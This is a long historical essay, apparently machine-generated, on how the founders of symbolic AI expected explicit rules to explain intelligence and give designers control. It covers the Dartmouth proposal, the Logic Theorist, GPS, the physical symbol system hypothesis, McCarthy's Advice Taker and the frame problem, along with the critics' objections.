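# The belief that explicit rules would explain intelligence and let designers control it

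## What the founders of symbolic AI expected from explicit rules

Symbolic artificial intelligence is an approach to building intelligent machines in which programmers write facts and explicit rules in human-readable symbols, and a computer works through them. The approach took shape in the United States between about 1955 and 1965 and dominated the field until the 1980s. Its main rival was the neural network, a system of simple connected units whose behaviour depends on numbers (weights) adjusted by training rather than written by a programmer.

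Many founders of symbolic AI set the study of brains aside. They are now associated with the belief that a person who writes down the rules of intelligent behaviour will learn what intelligence is and will stay in control of the machine that follows the rules. Control here means being able to specify what a system should do, foresee what it will do, and correct it without causing new faults. Either half of this belief could be true without the other. A payroll program can do what its designer intended without teaching anyone about the mind, and a program that settled an old question in psychology might still often behave in ways its author did not foresee.

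Critics later argued that people could inspect every step of a capable program and still be unable to explain it, predict its behavior or change it safely. The strength of this objection depends on what the founders wrote, and they asserted the claim about knowledge much more firmly than the claim about control.

### The founding texts

The best-known statement of this expectation is in a funding request. In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to hold a summer study at Dartmouth College. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) based the study on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, including learning, can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

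This claim is weaker than the one about knowledge. The claim is only that a precise description exists and that a machine could run it. It leaves open whether the description will consist of rules, and whether a machine that behaves intelligently explains anything. A mailing list attached to the proposal defines the problem by behaviour alone, requiring the machine to act in ways that people would call intelligent in a human being. A machine could meet that standard without helping anyone understand what intelligence is.

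The Dartmouth proposal discusses rules in its section on language. It speculates that people do much of their thinking by manipulating words under "rules of reasoning and rules of conjecture", but acknowledges that nobody has formulated the idea precisely or worked out examples. The next item on its agenda is "neuron nets". The individual research plans also put little emphasis on symbolic methods. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wanted to develop brain models in step with simple artificial environments. Marvin Minsky, then at Harvard, described a machine that would learn by trial and error and build up an internal model of its surroundings. Only John McCarthy, a Dartmouth mathematician, put a formal language at the centre of his plan. This interest led to his Advice Taker, a proposed program that people would improve by telling it facts.

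Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who came to Dartmouth with a theorem-proving program, made the strongest form of the claim about knowledge. According to Cordeschi's *AI Turns Fifty* (2007), they held that human behaviour is so complex that writing a program is more likely to lead to a theory than attempting the mathematics directly. Programming also exposes gaps that a theory in words can hide. They treated the program itself as the theory, and later generalised this view into the physical symbol system hypothesis, that symbol manipulation is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.

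The claim that rules would give designers control is harder to find. The closest the Dartmouth proposal comes to it is a complaint by Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. He wrote that a programmer ordinarily supplies a rule for each contingency, expects the machine to follow the rules "slavishly", and can be annoyed only at himself when the rules contradict each other. This gives the programmer control, along with responsibility for any fault, but Rochester wanted to move away from it because he was after originality. He thought a machine would probably need randomness to overcome "the shortsightedness and prejudices of the programmer". He wanted only a little randomness, because he expected that a program that executed a random number as an instruction once in every 10,000 steps would end in chaos.

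Anthony Oettinger, a pioneer of machine translation, was more confident about specification, the first part of control. At a symposium in March 1955, the biologist Otto Schmitt doubted that anyone could put the knowledge of what "democracy" is into a computer. Oettinger replied that programmers could in principle give the machine "in one swoop the whole background of explicit existing knowledge".

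Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey he finished in 1960, was more guarded. "A computer can do, in a sense, only what it is told to do," he wrote, and then explained the qualification: a programmer who does not know how to solve a problem can still tell the machine to search for a solution. The instruction is the programmer's own, and the answer may be news to him. Minsky also conceded that no generally accepted theory of intelligence existed. (He and the mathematician Norbert Wiener both came to doubt that programmers always understand their own programs.)

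The passage that comes closest to joining the two claims is in Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman's 1963 introduction to *Computers and Thought*, the main early anthology of the field. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, quotes their description of symbolic researchers, who build in as much complexity "as they are able to understand and communicate to a computer". On this description, designers must understand the complexity before they can build it in, so their understanding limits how complex the machine can be. The quoted passage does not say that designers will also understand the result, and this does not follow, because a person can understand each rule when adding it and still not know what several thousand of them will do together.

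Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who led the rival neural programme, attributed to the symbolic side an "implicit assumption" that it is relatively easy to specify the behaviour one wants, and that the only challenge is to design a device that produces it. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, an essay by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, a philosopher and an operations researcher at Berkeley, traces the outlook back through Leibniz, Hobbes and Descartes. In that tradition, understanding a domain means having a theory of it, made up of simple elements and the relations between them. Both are hostile readings, though Rosenblatt's fits Oettinger's reply to Schmitt rather well. The founders at most implied the broader promise that whoever writes the rules will also be able to foresee how the finished system will behave and repair it.

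### Neurons or symbols

In 1955, researchers could choose neural networks instead of symbols. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of idealised neurons that either fire or stay silent can compute logical functions. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that such networks could learn by strengthening the connections between neurons that are active together, until groups of neurons form "cell assemblies" that act as units.

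Rochester's test of Hebb's idea on an IBM 701 computer is a fair example of understanding gained by building something, in this case a neural network. Cordeschi reports that neurons that fired together in the first simulation did not form assemblies, so the theory as Hebb stated it was not enough. Rochester's group then adopted a revision by one of Hebb's students and got better results simulating 63 neurons, each connected to about eight others.

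Even so, Rochester was about to change his approach. In the Dartmouth proposal he wrote that a machine could be made original either by copying how the brain does it or by writing a program to solve some class of real problems that require originality. He thought either method would probably succeed eventually. Most of his work had followed the brain, but there seemed to be "too many unknown links between the activity of neurons and problem solving", so he planned to write a program next. At a conference that same year, Pitts divided the field into people who imitated the nervous system and people who imitated the mind, and expected both groups to reach the same result.

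Rosenblatt did not share the symbolic AI founders' expectations for explicit rules. His perceptron was a neural network that learned to sort patterns. The hardware version, the Mark I, connected a 400-pixel camera to eight outputs through 512 adjustable weights, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. At a press event in 1958, he showed a simulation that judged whether a square lay on the left or the right of a field and got 97 out of 100 correct. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy, which paid for the work, expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The simulation had learned only to tell left from right. Olazaran points out that the perceptron compared figures by how much they overlapped on its retina, so it could not have told scattered squares from scattered triangles of about the same size.

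Rosenblatt said that symbolic researchers ask what logical structure a system must have to show some property X. He preferred to ask what kind of system can evolve property X, and he held that one can answer this question without answering the first. If he was right, people can obtain intelligent behaviour without first knowing its rules, and building a mind is much less closely tied to understanding one than Newell and Simon supposed. Rosenblatt still wanted a theory, but he wanted to start with axioms for the physical network and have a mathematician work out its behaviour from them, whereas his opponents started with the behaviour and designed a system to produce it.

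### Why symbols prevailed

By 1970 research on neural networks had shrunk to a few poorly funded groups, partly because symbolic programs seemed to have achieved more. By 1956 Newell and Simon had a program that proved theorems in elementary logic, while perceptron researchers needed a great deal of mathematics to get a machine to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones. Dreyfus and Dreyfus object that this comparison favoured symbols only because everyone assumed that thinking was separate from pattern recognition and more important. In 1968 Minsky proposed setting learning aside until researchers better understood how to represent and use knowledge, because programs with built-in methods and specific knowledge solved harder problems than networks that started from nothing.

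Symbolic researchers also had better tools. Formal logic and the theory of computation dated from the 1930s or earlier, and digital computers were already available. Rosenblatt complained that the mathematics of his networks lagged behind. McCarthy's programming language LISP stored data in chains, with each item holding the address of the next, so a program could insert a symbol into an expression by changing a few addresses instead of moving everything after it. Access to computers mattered too, and Olazaran notes that the neural network group at Stanford Research Institute had none for simulations until 1964.

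Funding also favoured the symbolic founders. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, provided about 75 per cent of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964, according to a figure Olazaran takes from the historian James Fleck, and it concentrated its grants on a few centres led by the symbolic founders. An official at the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main sponsor, recalled having $40,000 or $50,000 to give where ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Military funding alone explains little, because both camps depended on it, but it mattered which office paid and how much.

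In the last and best-known episode, Minsky and Seymour Papert, who together ran the AI laboratory at MIT, circulated drafts of *Perceptrons* from about 1965 and published the book in 1969. They proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights needs an absurdly large number of components to tell whether the number of lit points on its retina is odd or even, or whether a figure is all in one piece. The proofs were correct but did not cover networks with more layers. The book offered only an "intuitive judgment" that the extension to more layers was "sterile". David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that no perceptron enthusiast would call the one-layer machine typical. Most of the field nevertheless believed the book had discredited neural networks in general. Papert later acknowledged "some hostility" behind the research, and said it was motivated partly by the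 money and effort going to misleading applications of networks.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus blame a philosophical prejudice against holism, the idea that a network can store what it has learned across the whole network rather than in any particular place, but they say that prejudice alone is too simple an explanation. Olazaran emphasizes institutions. One side had ARPA, the computers and the main laboratories, and Rosenblatt's camp had no means of replying. Olazaran's framework favours this conclusion from the start, because it holds that technical superiority is established only by the end of a controversy and so cannot cause that end. The chronology is independent evidence for his account, though. The same Navy official was certain that Rosenblatt had already failed to attract larger sums well before the book appeared, so the book cannot have started the decline. But networks also had a technical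 problem, because nobody at the time had a workable way to train several layers.

Convenient programming languages, large grants and theorems about logic gave researchers good reasons to write symbolic programs in 1965, but none of these was evidence that a designer could predict or correct the behavior of a large symbolic program.

### Three rules, run by hand

A very small system is enough to show how such a program works, and where control begins to slip. Most of the systems in later sections consist of production rules, instructions of the form "if these conditions hold, do or conclude this". Here are three, for a lamp that will not light:

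1. If the lamp is dark and its switch is on, conclude that something is broken.
2. If something is broken and the neighbouring lamp is lit, conclude that the bulb has failed.
3. If the bulb has failed, advise a new bulb.

The rules and the facts a user enters make up the knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, selects rules and applies them. It contains nothing about lamps and would run just as well on rules about tax.

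Suppose the user enters three facts: the lamp is dark, the switch is on, and the neighbouring lamp is lit. The engine compares each rule with the facts. Only rule 1 matches, so the engine adds "something is broken" to the knowledge base. On the next pass, rule 2 matches, and the engine adds "the bulb has failed". Rule 3 then produces the advice. On the fourth pass, no rule adds anything new, so the engine stops.

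With three rules, the engine can try everything. This is impossible for larger problems. Minsky put the number of move choices in a full search of checkers at about 10^40, and in chess at about 10^120. Programmers therefore add heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing success, such as "try the rule with the most conditions first."

A neural network could handle the lamp example with a single unit. Each of its three inputs is 1 if the corresponding fact holds and 0 if it does not. The unit multiplies the inputs by the weights 0.9, 1.3 and 0.7, adds the results, and signals "new bulb" when the total reaches 2.4. All three facts together give 2.9, and no two of them give more than 2.2. Nobody needs to choose these numbers, because training can start from arbitrary weights and adjust them after each wrong answer. With so few weights, a reader can still work out that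 the unit requires all three facts. But no step in the calculation corresponds to "something is broken", so there is no chain of reasons to give for the answer.

### Four questions for each case

Four questions can be used to compare systems as different as a medical program and a chess database. The questions are original to this comparison and do not come from the founders or their critics.

- **Can people inspect it?** If every stored item and every step is open to view, the system is transparent in principle. The three lamp rules are, and so is the single neural unit.
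- **Can people explain it?** An explanation says why the system did what it did. For the lamp, a user can walk back from the advice through rules 3, 2 and 1.
- **Can people predict it?** The lamp system takes three yes-or-no facts, which makes eight possible cases, and anyone can tabulate them in a minute. Thirty such facts would make over a billion cases. Reading the table at one line a second would take 34 years.
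- **Can people correct it?** A correction must remove one fault without causing another.

The last question is already awkward with three rules. Suppose the neighbouring lamp turns out to be on a different fuse, and the dark lamp's own fuse has blown. The system wrongly advises a new bulb. An engineer adds a fourth rule, which advises a new fuse if something is broken and the fuse has blown. Now the system advises both a new fuse and a new bulb, because rule 2 still applies. The engineer then changes rule 2 so that it applies only if the fuse is intact. This stops the double advice, but the system now gives no answer in the original case, which it used to get right, because nobody had entered anything about a fuse.

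Understanding a system means being able to explain and predict its behavior. Controlling it also requires prediction, along with the ability to specify what it should do and correct it when it goes wrong, so a failure to predict weakens both understanding and control. A system is impenetrable in practice when no one can explain, predict or safely change it in the time available, even though every part can be inspected.

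The larger ambition of understanding intelligence is a separate matter, because it means having a general account of what makes any system intelligent. The lamp program does well on the first three questions but contributes nothing to that account. Conversely, a researcher might have a sound general theory of how networks learn but be unable to say why a particular trained network gave a particular answer. At the 1955 symposium, Oettinger drew a related distinction between building efficient machines to aid human work and using machines to understand the brain. He observed that people learned to fly by means quite unlike a bird's. A program's success at its task therefore does not establish whether it taught anyone something general about intelligence, which has to be judged separately in each case.

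## The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver as theories of thought

Newell and Simon combined Oettinger's two aims, expecting a single program to solve problems and to explain how people solve them. Their first example was the Logic Theorist, which looks for proofs in elementary logic. They conceived it in December 1955, according to *Allen Newell*, a memoir published by the National Academies Press, and developed it with Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California.

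In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon presented the Logic Theorist to psychologists. They held that explaining a piece of behaviour means giving a program of elementary information processes that generates it. They deliberately left out the brain, calling the search for the neural mechanisms that carry out these processes "a task for another level of theory construction".

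### Working backwards to a proof

A proof in elementary logic is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom, a previously proved theorem, or a consequence of earlier statements under a fixed rule. As in chess, the rules determine which steps are legal but not which are useful. A program that tried legal sequences blindly would almost always run out of time or memory because there are so many.

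The Logic Theorist therefore starts from the statement it has to prove and works back towards something already in its memory. It tries its methods in a fixed order:

- **Substitution** looks for a stored axiom or theorem that becomes the target when other expressions take the place of its variables. The program may also rewrite a connective by its definition, since "A implies B" means "not-A or B".
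- **Detachment** looks for a stored theorem of the form "A implies B", where B is the target, and makes A the new problem.
- **Chaining** applies to a target of the form "a implies c". If "a implies b" is in memory, "b implies c" becomes the new problem. The program can also chain from the other end.

Suppose the target is "(p implies not-p) implies not-p", which means that a statement implying its own falsehood is false. The program first counts the target's levels, its distinct variables and the places those variables fill. The target has one variable, with two places on the left and one on the right. The axiom "(p or p) implies p" has the same counts, so the program tries to match the two. On the right, the target has not-p where the axiom has p, so the program substitutes not-p for p throughout the axiom and gets "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". By the definition of "implies", it can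 then rewrite "not-p or not-p" as "p implies not-p", which produces the target and completes the proof.

Other proofs involve dead ends. For "p implies p", the program finds nothing suitable for substitution. Detachment then leads it to the problem "prove p", which is hopeless because p is not true in general. Chaining succeeds because "p implies (p or p)" is already in memory and the remaining step, "(p or p) implies p", is an axiom.

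### Thirty-eight theorems out of fifty-two

Newell and colleagues gave the program the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked through them in order and stored each one it proved for later use. It proved 38, or 73 per cent. About half of the proofs took less than a minute and most of the others took one to five minutes, but a few took 15 to 45 minutes.

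On the other 14 the program stopped without a proof. These were also theorems, so its failure to prove a statement did not show that the statement was unprovable. One obstacle was time, which rose sharply, perhaps exponentially, with each extra step in a proof. The program also depended heavily on what it had proved before. With all the earlier theorems in memory, it proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. When the experimenters left only the axioms in memory, it failed. After they put back one helpful theorem, it found a three-step proof in 15 minutes.

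An engineer who tried to improve the program by adding true and relevant statements could also have slowed it down. The program spent about 45 minutes on Theorem 2.48 when it had every earlier theorem available, but only about 15 when it had just the axioms and one other theorem, because the longer list led to many fruitless attempts.

Newell and colleagues wrote that they knew exactly what was in the Logic Theorist's memory at the start, since they had put it there, but that this was quite different from being able to predict everything it would do. The program was so complex that the only way to predict its behaviour in detail was for a person to work through it by hand. The same paper states that one can deduce a system's behaviour "unequivocally" from its program. Both statements are true, because the deduction consists of running the program. The Logic Theorist was one of the first symbolic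 programs, and its behaviour was already much harder to predict than to explain afterwards, when its designers could print out every method it had tried and every subproblem it had created.

### From a working program to a theory

Newell, Shaw and Simon admitted that they had built the Logic Theorist to prove theorems, without fitting it to data about people, and had chosen its elementary operations partly for convenience. They had believed from the start that a practical program would need many of the processes people use, and they counted the program's success as their most important evidence that it resembled a person.

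Their other evidence was qualitative. Like the program, people find a problem easier after suitable preparatory problems or a hint. The program also showed what psychologists call "set", a readiness to respond in one way. While it searched for theorems suited to substitution, it passed over those that would have suited detachment. Before its first proof, it spent about twenty seconds computing descriptions of the axioms, which saved about a third of the computing time later. They compared this preparation to a person getting ready for a task.

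Nobody added these effects to make the program look human, which counts in the theory's favour. But its authors found it difficult to see how they could have avoided them. Any program that examines possibilities one after another will examine some before others. The effects support the idea that people search in sequence, but they are much weaker evidence that people search as the Logic Theorist does.

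Newell and colleagues knew the standard objection that "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process". They replied that showing a theory's mechanisms can produce the behaviour is strong evidence for the theory when no other theory can show the same. The main alternative they had devised was an exhaustive search, which they estimated would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that their program proved in minutes.

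At a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957, Simon read the address later published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). It predicted that within ten years most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or qualitative statements about what such programs are like. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that the speech drew heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians. Simon did not retreat, and later compared programs to the systems of differential equations used in physics, claiming the same standing for them as theories.

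Taken literally, the prediction failed, since most psychological theories in 1967 were not programs. Its second half is harder to judge because many psychologists had begun to describe memory and attention as information processing, which a generous reader could call a qualitative statement about programs.

### Means and ends

The same three men began the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957 to separate the method of solving problems from the subject matter. GPS uses means-ends analysis. It compares the present situation with the goal, selects the most important difference, and looks up an action that reduces differences of that kind. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal, which the program handles the same way.

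A two-disk version of the Tower of Hanoi shows the method. A small disk lies on top of a large one on the leftmost of three pegs. The solver must move both to the rightmost peg, one at a time, without ever placing the large disk on the small one.

1. The most important difference is that the large disk is on the wrong peg. The relevant action is to move it to the right peg.
2. The small disk is in the way, so GPS sets a new goal of clearing the large disk while keeping the right peg free.
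3. Moving the small disk to the middle peg achieves this. GPS then moves the large disk to the right peg.
4. One difference remains, the position of the small disk, and GPS moves it to the right peg.

The solution depends on ranking the large disk first. If GPS had dealt with the small disk first, it would have moved that disk straight to the right peg and blocked the large one. A person supplied this ranking, along with the list of possible differences and a table of the actions that reduce each one, so some of the insight was already in the description of the puzzle.

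In *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969), George Ernst and Newell tested the program on eleven tasks to see how general it was. Several were puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, missionaries and cannibals crossing a river, and measuring water with jugs. The program also did some symbolic integration, proved a theorem in predicate logic, parsed sentences and continued series of letters. It attempted the bridges of Königsberg, which has no solution. The range is impressive for one program, but the tasks were small, and GPS did not have to formulate them itself, because a person had already stated the starting point, the goal and the permitted actions exactly.

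### Comparing a program with a person thinking aloud

GPS gave Newell and Simon a better way to test whether a program worked as people do. They recorded people thinking aloud while solving a problem, then compared the transcript, called a protocol, with the program's printed steps. Newell and colleagues had already distinguished thinking aloud from asking people for theories about their own minds. They argued that talking while working is behaviour, just as circling an answer on a test is. What the talk reveals about the underlying processes is a separate question, and it is easier to answer for a machine because the experimenter can establish exactly how the printout relates to the internal steps.

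In *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought* (1961), Newell and Simon examined a student who had to turn "(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)" into "not-(not-Q and P)" using twelve given rules. He first considered a rule that keeps one half of an "and" statement and drops the other, but rejected it because he would lose either the P or the Q. GPS tried the same rule and rejected it for the same reason.

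The match was not exact even here. GPS tried keeping the left half, found that the Q was missing, and then went through a separate cycle for the right half. The student dismissed both possibilities in one remark. Newell and Simon suggested that he might have gone through both cycles silently. The transcript is also compatible with Hubert Dreyfus's suggestion, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), that the student may have seen that the two cases were symmetrical and dealt with them together.

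A later difference between the student and GPS was more awkward. The student rewrote both halves of the expression, found that the next rule did not quite fit, and said he should have changed only the left half. GPS had no mechanism for looking back at a step and revising it. Newell and Simon acknowledged this but still considered the program a good first approximation.

Newell and Simon later fitted their models more closely to what people did. *Human Problem Solving* (1972) includes a long analysis of a student working out which digits the letters stand for in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. A set of 14 production rules accounted for roughly four-fifths of the steps they identified in his speech, a close match for twenty minutes of one person's thinking. But they had written the rules after studying the same transcript, so the figure measures how compactly they could describe what he had done.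 Predicting how he solved his next puzzle would have been stronger evidence.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) moved from particular programs to intelligence in general. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that combines physical patterns, called symbols, into structures called expressions. Its processes create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also designate a process, which the system can then carry out. Any general-purpose computer comes close to this definition.

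Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They defined general intelligent action as behaviour with the same scope as a human being's, suited to the system's ends and adapted to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. They used "necessary" to mean that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" to mean that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised further to show general intelligence.

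These claims are very different. A single generally intelligent system without such symbols would refute "necessary", and neural networks that perform well without hand-written rules are the obvious place to look for one. "Sufficient" means only that a suitable organisation exists, so the failure of any particular program is only weak evidence against it, since another might succeed. The claim doesn't specify how to build such a system or imply that its builders will understand it.

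Newell and Simon insisted that the hypothesis was empirical and could be false. They compared it with the germ theory of disease, which guides researchers toward a certain kind of cause and remains valuable although many diseases have other causes. The comparison supports using the hypothesis to guide research better than it supports the word "necessary", which allows no exceptions. Dreyfus and Dreyfus add that Newell and Simon begin the lecture by offering the claim as a hypothesis and end by treating it as something research has already revealed. They trace the claim to Wittgenstein's early philosophy, in which the mind pictures a world of independent facts.

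### Different programs, same behaviour

Newell and colleagues had relied on the absence of a fully specified rival to the Logic Theorist, but one soon appeared. In 1959 the logician Hao Wang used an IBM 704 computer to prove 200 propositions from *Principia* and 150 theorems of first-order logic (Zhang, 2022, *A Historical Interaction between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*). Wang's program broke statements down systematically according to their connectives and did not try to imitate human search. It proved theorems far better than the Logic Theorist, yet few people would propose it as an account of how students do logic. A program's success at a task therefore does not show that people do the task in the same way.

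Chess programs later illustrated the same point. The IEEE Computer Society's biographical entry *Herbert A. Simon* contrasts two programs by Simon and his colleagues, which modelled the highly selective search of human players, with stronger ones that relied on massive computing power.

Newell and Simon responded by comparing intermediate steps as well as results, which is why the protocols mattered so much to them. In 1976 they also emphasised that researchers can open up a program and relate its structure to its behaviour. This is an advantage over a theory in words, but researchers who can inspect every step GPS takes still have to guess what the student did before he spoke. Matching more of the steps rules out more rival programs but never leaves just one.

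### Names that promise too much

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, complained in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) that programmers in his field give a procedure a name such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then mistake the name for an achievement. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" and recommended renaming the procedure G0034 to see whether anybody still believes that it implements some part of understanding. One of his examples was GPS, because he thought that the name "General Problem Solver" had caused needless excitement and that an honest name would have been "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

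The test is easy to apply to the Logic Theorist because Stefferud (1963), in *The Logic Theory Machine*, published a detailed listing of a version rewritten for teaching. Newell and colleagues said that the program used "concepts", meaning groups of theorems with the same description. Without the label, the program is sorting theorems by three counts. A psychologist would learn very little from this about how people form and use the concept of a debt or a family.

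In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon defended their use of psychological terms by arguing that the Logic Theorist gave a definite meaning to words that psychologists had used vaguely. In the debate about whether animals and people solve problems by insight or by trial and error, for instance, they could point out that the program did both. It searched by trial and error, but the structure of the problem determined where it searched. This defence works well for "insight" and "set", where the program has a measurable effect to compare with a human one, but badly for "concept", where the program's version leaves out nearly everything people wanted explained.

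### Skill without rules

Dreyfus's objection would apply even to a program that matched every transcript. He distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. He argued that people follow explicit rules when they are new to a task or get stuck, but that a skilled driver or chess player sees what the situation requires and responds. In his view, this ability depends on bodily habits, purposes and common sense that nobody has stated as rules. If he was right, Newell and Simon had chosen their evidence from the cases that best suited their theory, unfamiliar symbolic puzzles that people solve slowly enough to talk through.

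He also warned against treating a rule that describes behaviour as a rule that produces it. A planet does not solve the differential equation that describes its path. Newell and colleagues had compared a program to the differential equation that describes an electrical circuit. On that comparison, a program could accurately describe a person's thinking without the person executing anything like it. But the same paper also makes the stronger claim, which Dreyfus denied, that computers can carry out "the same sequences of information processes that humans execute".

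Simon replied to the argument from skill that intuition is recognition. In experiments he published with William Chase in 1973, chess masters who saw a position for about five seconds could reconstruct it much better than novices if it came from a real game. When the pieces were placed randomly, their advantage nearly disappeared. Simon concluded that masters have stored many familiar patterns, each linked to suitable moves. A production rule such as "if this pattern is on the board, consider this move" can express such a link, even if the player isn't aware of it.

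The experiments show that expert intuition depends on memory for particular patterns, which makes it less mysterious than Dreyfus suggested, but they don't show that the brain stores these patterns as symbolic conditions. A rule that begins "if this pattern is on the board" does not explain how a player recognizes the pattern, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus regard recognition as the larger part of expertise.

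### What Soar and ACT-R kept

Newell came to think that separate programs for separate tasks would not produce a theory of the mind. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces his work from the Logic Theorist and GPS, through production systems, to Soar, which Newell, Laird and Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes meant for every task. It still solves problems by searching through possible situations, and it stores long-term knowledge as production rules. When the rules do not determine the next step, Soar sets up a subgoal to resolve the impasse, much as GPS did with an obstacle. It then stores the result as a new rule so it does not have to resolve the same impasse again.

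ACT-R, which John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University, also combines production rules with goals. It adds a numerical level of activation to each stored fact, which the modeller does not write as a rule. Activation rises with recent and frequent use and determines whether and how quickly the system retrieves the fact. Researchers can therefore use ACT-R to predict reaction times and errors as well as the order of steps.

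A fixed architecture partly addresses the objection that different programs can produce the same behaviour. A modeller who must use the same memory and the same timing for arithmetic, driving and recalling lists has much less freedom than Newell and Simon had when they wrote 14 rules for one student. Some freedom remains because researchers still write many of the rules for each task. Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour alone cannot determine which mental representation a person uses, because a theorist can compensate for a different representation by changing the processes that operate on it.

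## The Advice Taker and control by stating facts

Anyone who wanted the Logic Theorist or GPS to behave differently had to understand the program's code and rewrite part of it. At a symposium near London in November 1958, John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a machine that people could redirect by stating facts to it, more or less as they redirect each other. McCarthy (1959), in *Programs with Common Sense*, expected its behaviour to be "improvable merely by making statements to it". The person making the statements would need little or no knowledge of the program or of the information it already had.

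This comes closer to promising control than anything in the Dartmouth proposal, although it covers only instruction and correction. McCarthy did not claim that people would foresee everything the machine deduced from what they told it.

### Telling instead of programming

The Logic Theorist treated formulas as data, but its search methods were written into the code. McCarthy wanted to state those methods, including all the heuristics, as sentences too, so that people could change them as they would any other fact.

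He compared two ways of giving instructions. Programmers mostly give a machine orders in sequence, whereas people mostly describe a situation to each other and add an order or two about what they want. Orders run faster and require no prior knowledge in the machine, but the effect of each order depends on its place in the sequence and on the machine's state. Descriptions depend much less on order and state, so a person can add an afterthought without finding the right place for it, and the machine can combine the new fact with those it already has.

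McCarthy also thought that other representations made improvement difficult. A researcher could try random changes to a neural network or to machine code, but a small, interesting change in behaviour rarely corresponds to a small change in either. He compared this to altering an animal's blueprints, which would usually produce a wart or parts that fail to meet. But a general principle of good play in checkers takes only a sentence or two to state. He concluded that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it.

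### Walking to the car

McCarthy's example is a man who is at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. In plain English, the machine starts with these sentences:

- I am at my desk. The desk and the car are at home. Home and the airport are in the county.
- If one thing is at a second and the second is at a third, the first is at the third.
- I can walk between any two places at home. If I am at the car, I can drive between any two places in the county.
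- Going to a place results in being there.
- I want to be at the airport.
- If a series of actions would bring about something I want, do the first action in the series.

The deduction then runs as follows:

1. The desk and the car are both at home, so I can walk from one to the other.
2. After walking, I will be at the car.
3. Home and the airport are both in the county, so from the car I can drive to the airport.
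4. Walking and then driving would therefore take me from the desk to the airport.
5. I want to be there, so: do walk from the desk to the car.

When the program deduces a sentence that begins with "do", it carries out the action. Nobody has written a procedure for getting to airports. To have the machine consider bicycles, a user could add that there is a bicycle at home and that people can cycle anywhere in the county, and the same program would find the new route.

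### Bar-Hillel's objection

In the discussion that followed *Programs with Common Sense*, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician from Jerusalem, said that the paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", which a colleague had recently proposed founding.

He began with the word "at". If it means "in the immediate neighbourhood of", then the second sentence on the list is false, because a chain of neighbours would put everything next to everything else. McCarthy replied that he meant the relation between a place and a smaller place inside it, and had used "at" only as a convenient label. The deduction works with that meaning, but the misunderstanding is a problem for the larger proposal. A professional logician had read the axioms and misunderstood their main term, so a user who adds sentences without knowing the program could easily do the same and tell the machine something false.

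Bar-Hillel also doubted that the conclusion followed in any serious sense. A taxi might be cheaper, the man might cancel his flight, and the example doesn't include the plane's departure time. McCarthy agreed that the model was too simple for practical use. He had meant it only for studying the kinds of reasoning involved.

Bar-Hillel's most important question was how a machine with "countless millions of facts" would pick out the few it needed. He thought this was many orders of magnitude harder than the problem Newell and Simon had tackled in elementary logic. McCarthy answered a narrower question, explaining that the machine should not store a fact such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport", because it would need one for every pair of places, or almost half a million for a thousand places. General rules spare the machine from storing all these facts, but it must still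 find the relevant rules.

Bar-Hillel and McCarthy disagreed most clearly about what would happen as the examples grew. Bar-Hillel expected the complexity to rise by many orders of magnitude before the argument became sound. McCarthy thought the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that solving them would make it easy to add complexity.

Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of pattern recognition, thought logical consistency was the wrong test. He asked whether small changes to the program could make it work as McCarthy wanted, and said nobody knew yet. The Advice Taker was only a proposal, so researchers first had to look for the answer in its logic.

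### What does not change

McCarthy was right that the difficulties would appear in small examples. He and Patrick Hayes, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, found one in 1969 while formalising a telephone call. They were using the situation calculus, a notation that describes the world as a series of situations, with each action leading from one to the next. They tried to prove that a caller who looks up a number in the telephone book and then dials it will end up in conversation. The proof failed because their axioms did not imply that he still had a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home. They added statements to this effect, which they admitted were ad hoc.

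They called this the frame problem. McCarthy (1987), in *The Frame Problem Today*, defined it as the problem of describing an action's effects without stating everything the action leaves unchanged.

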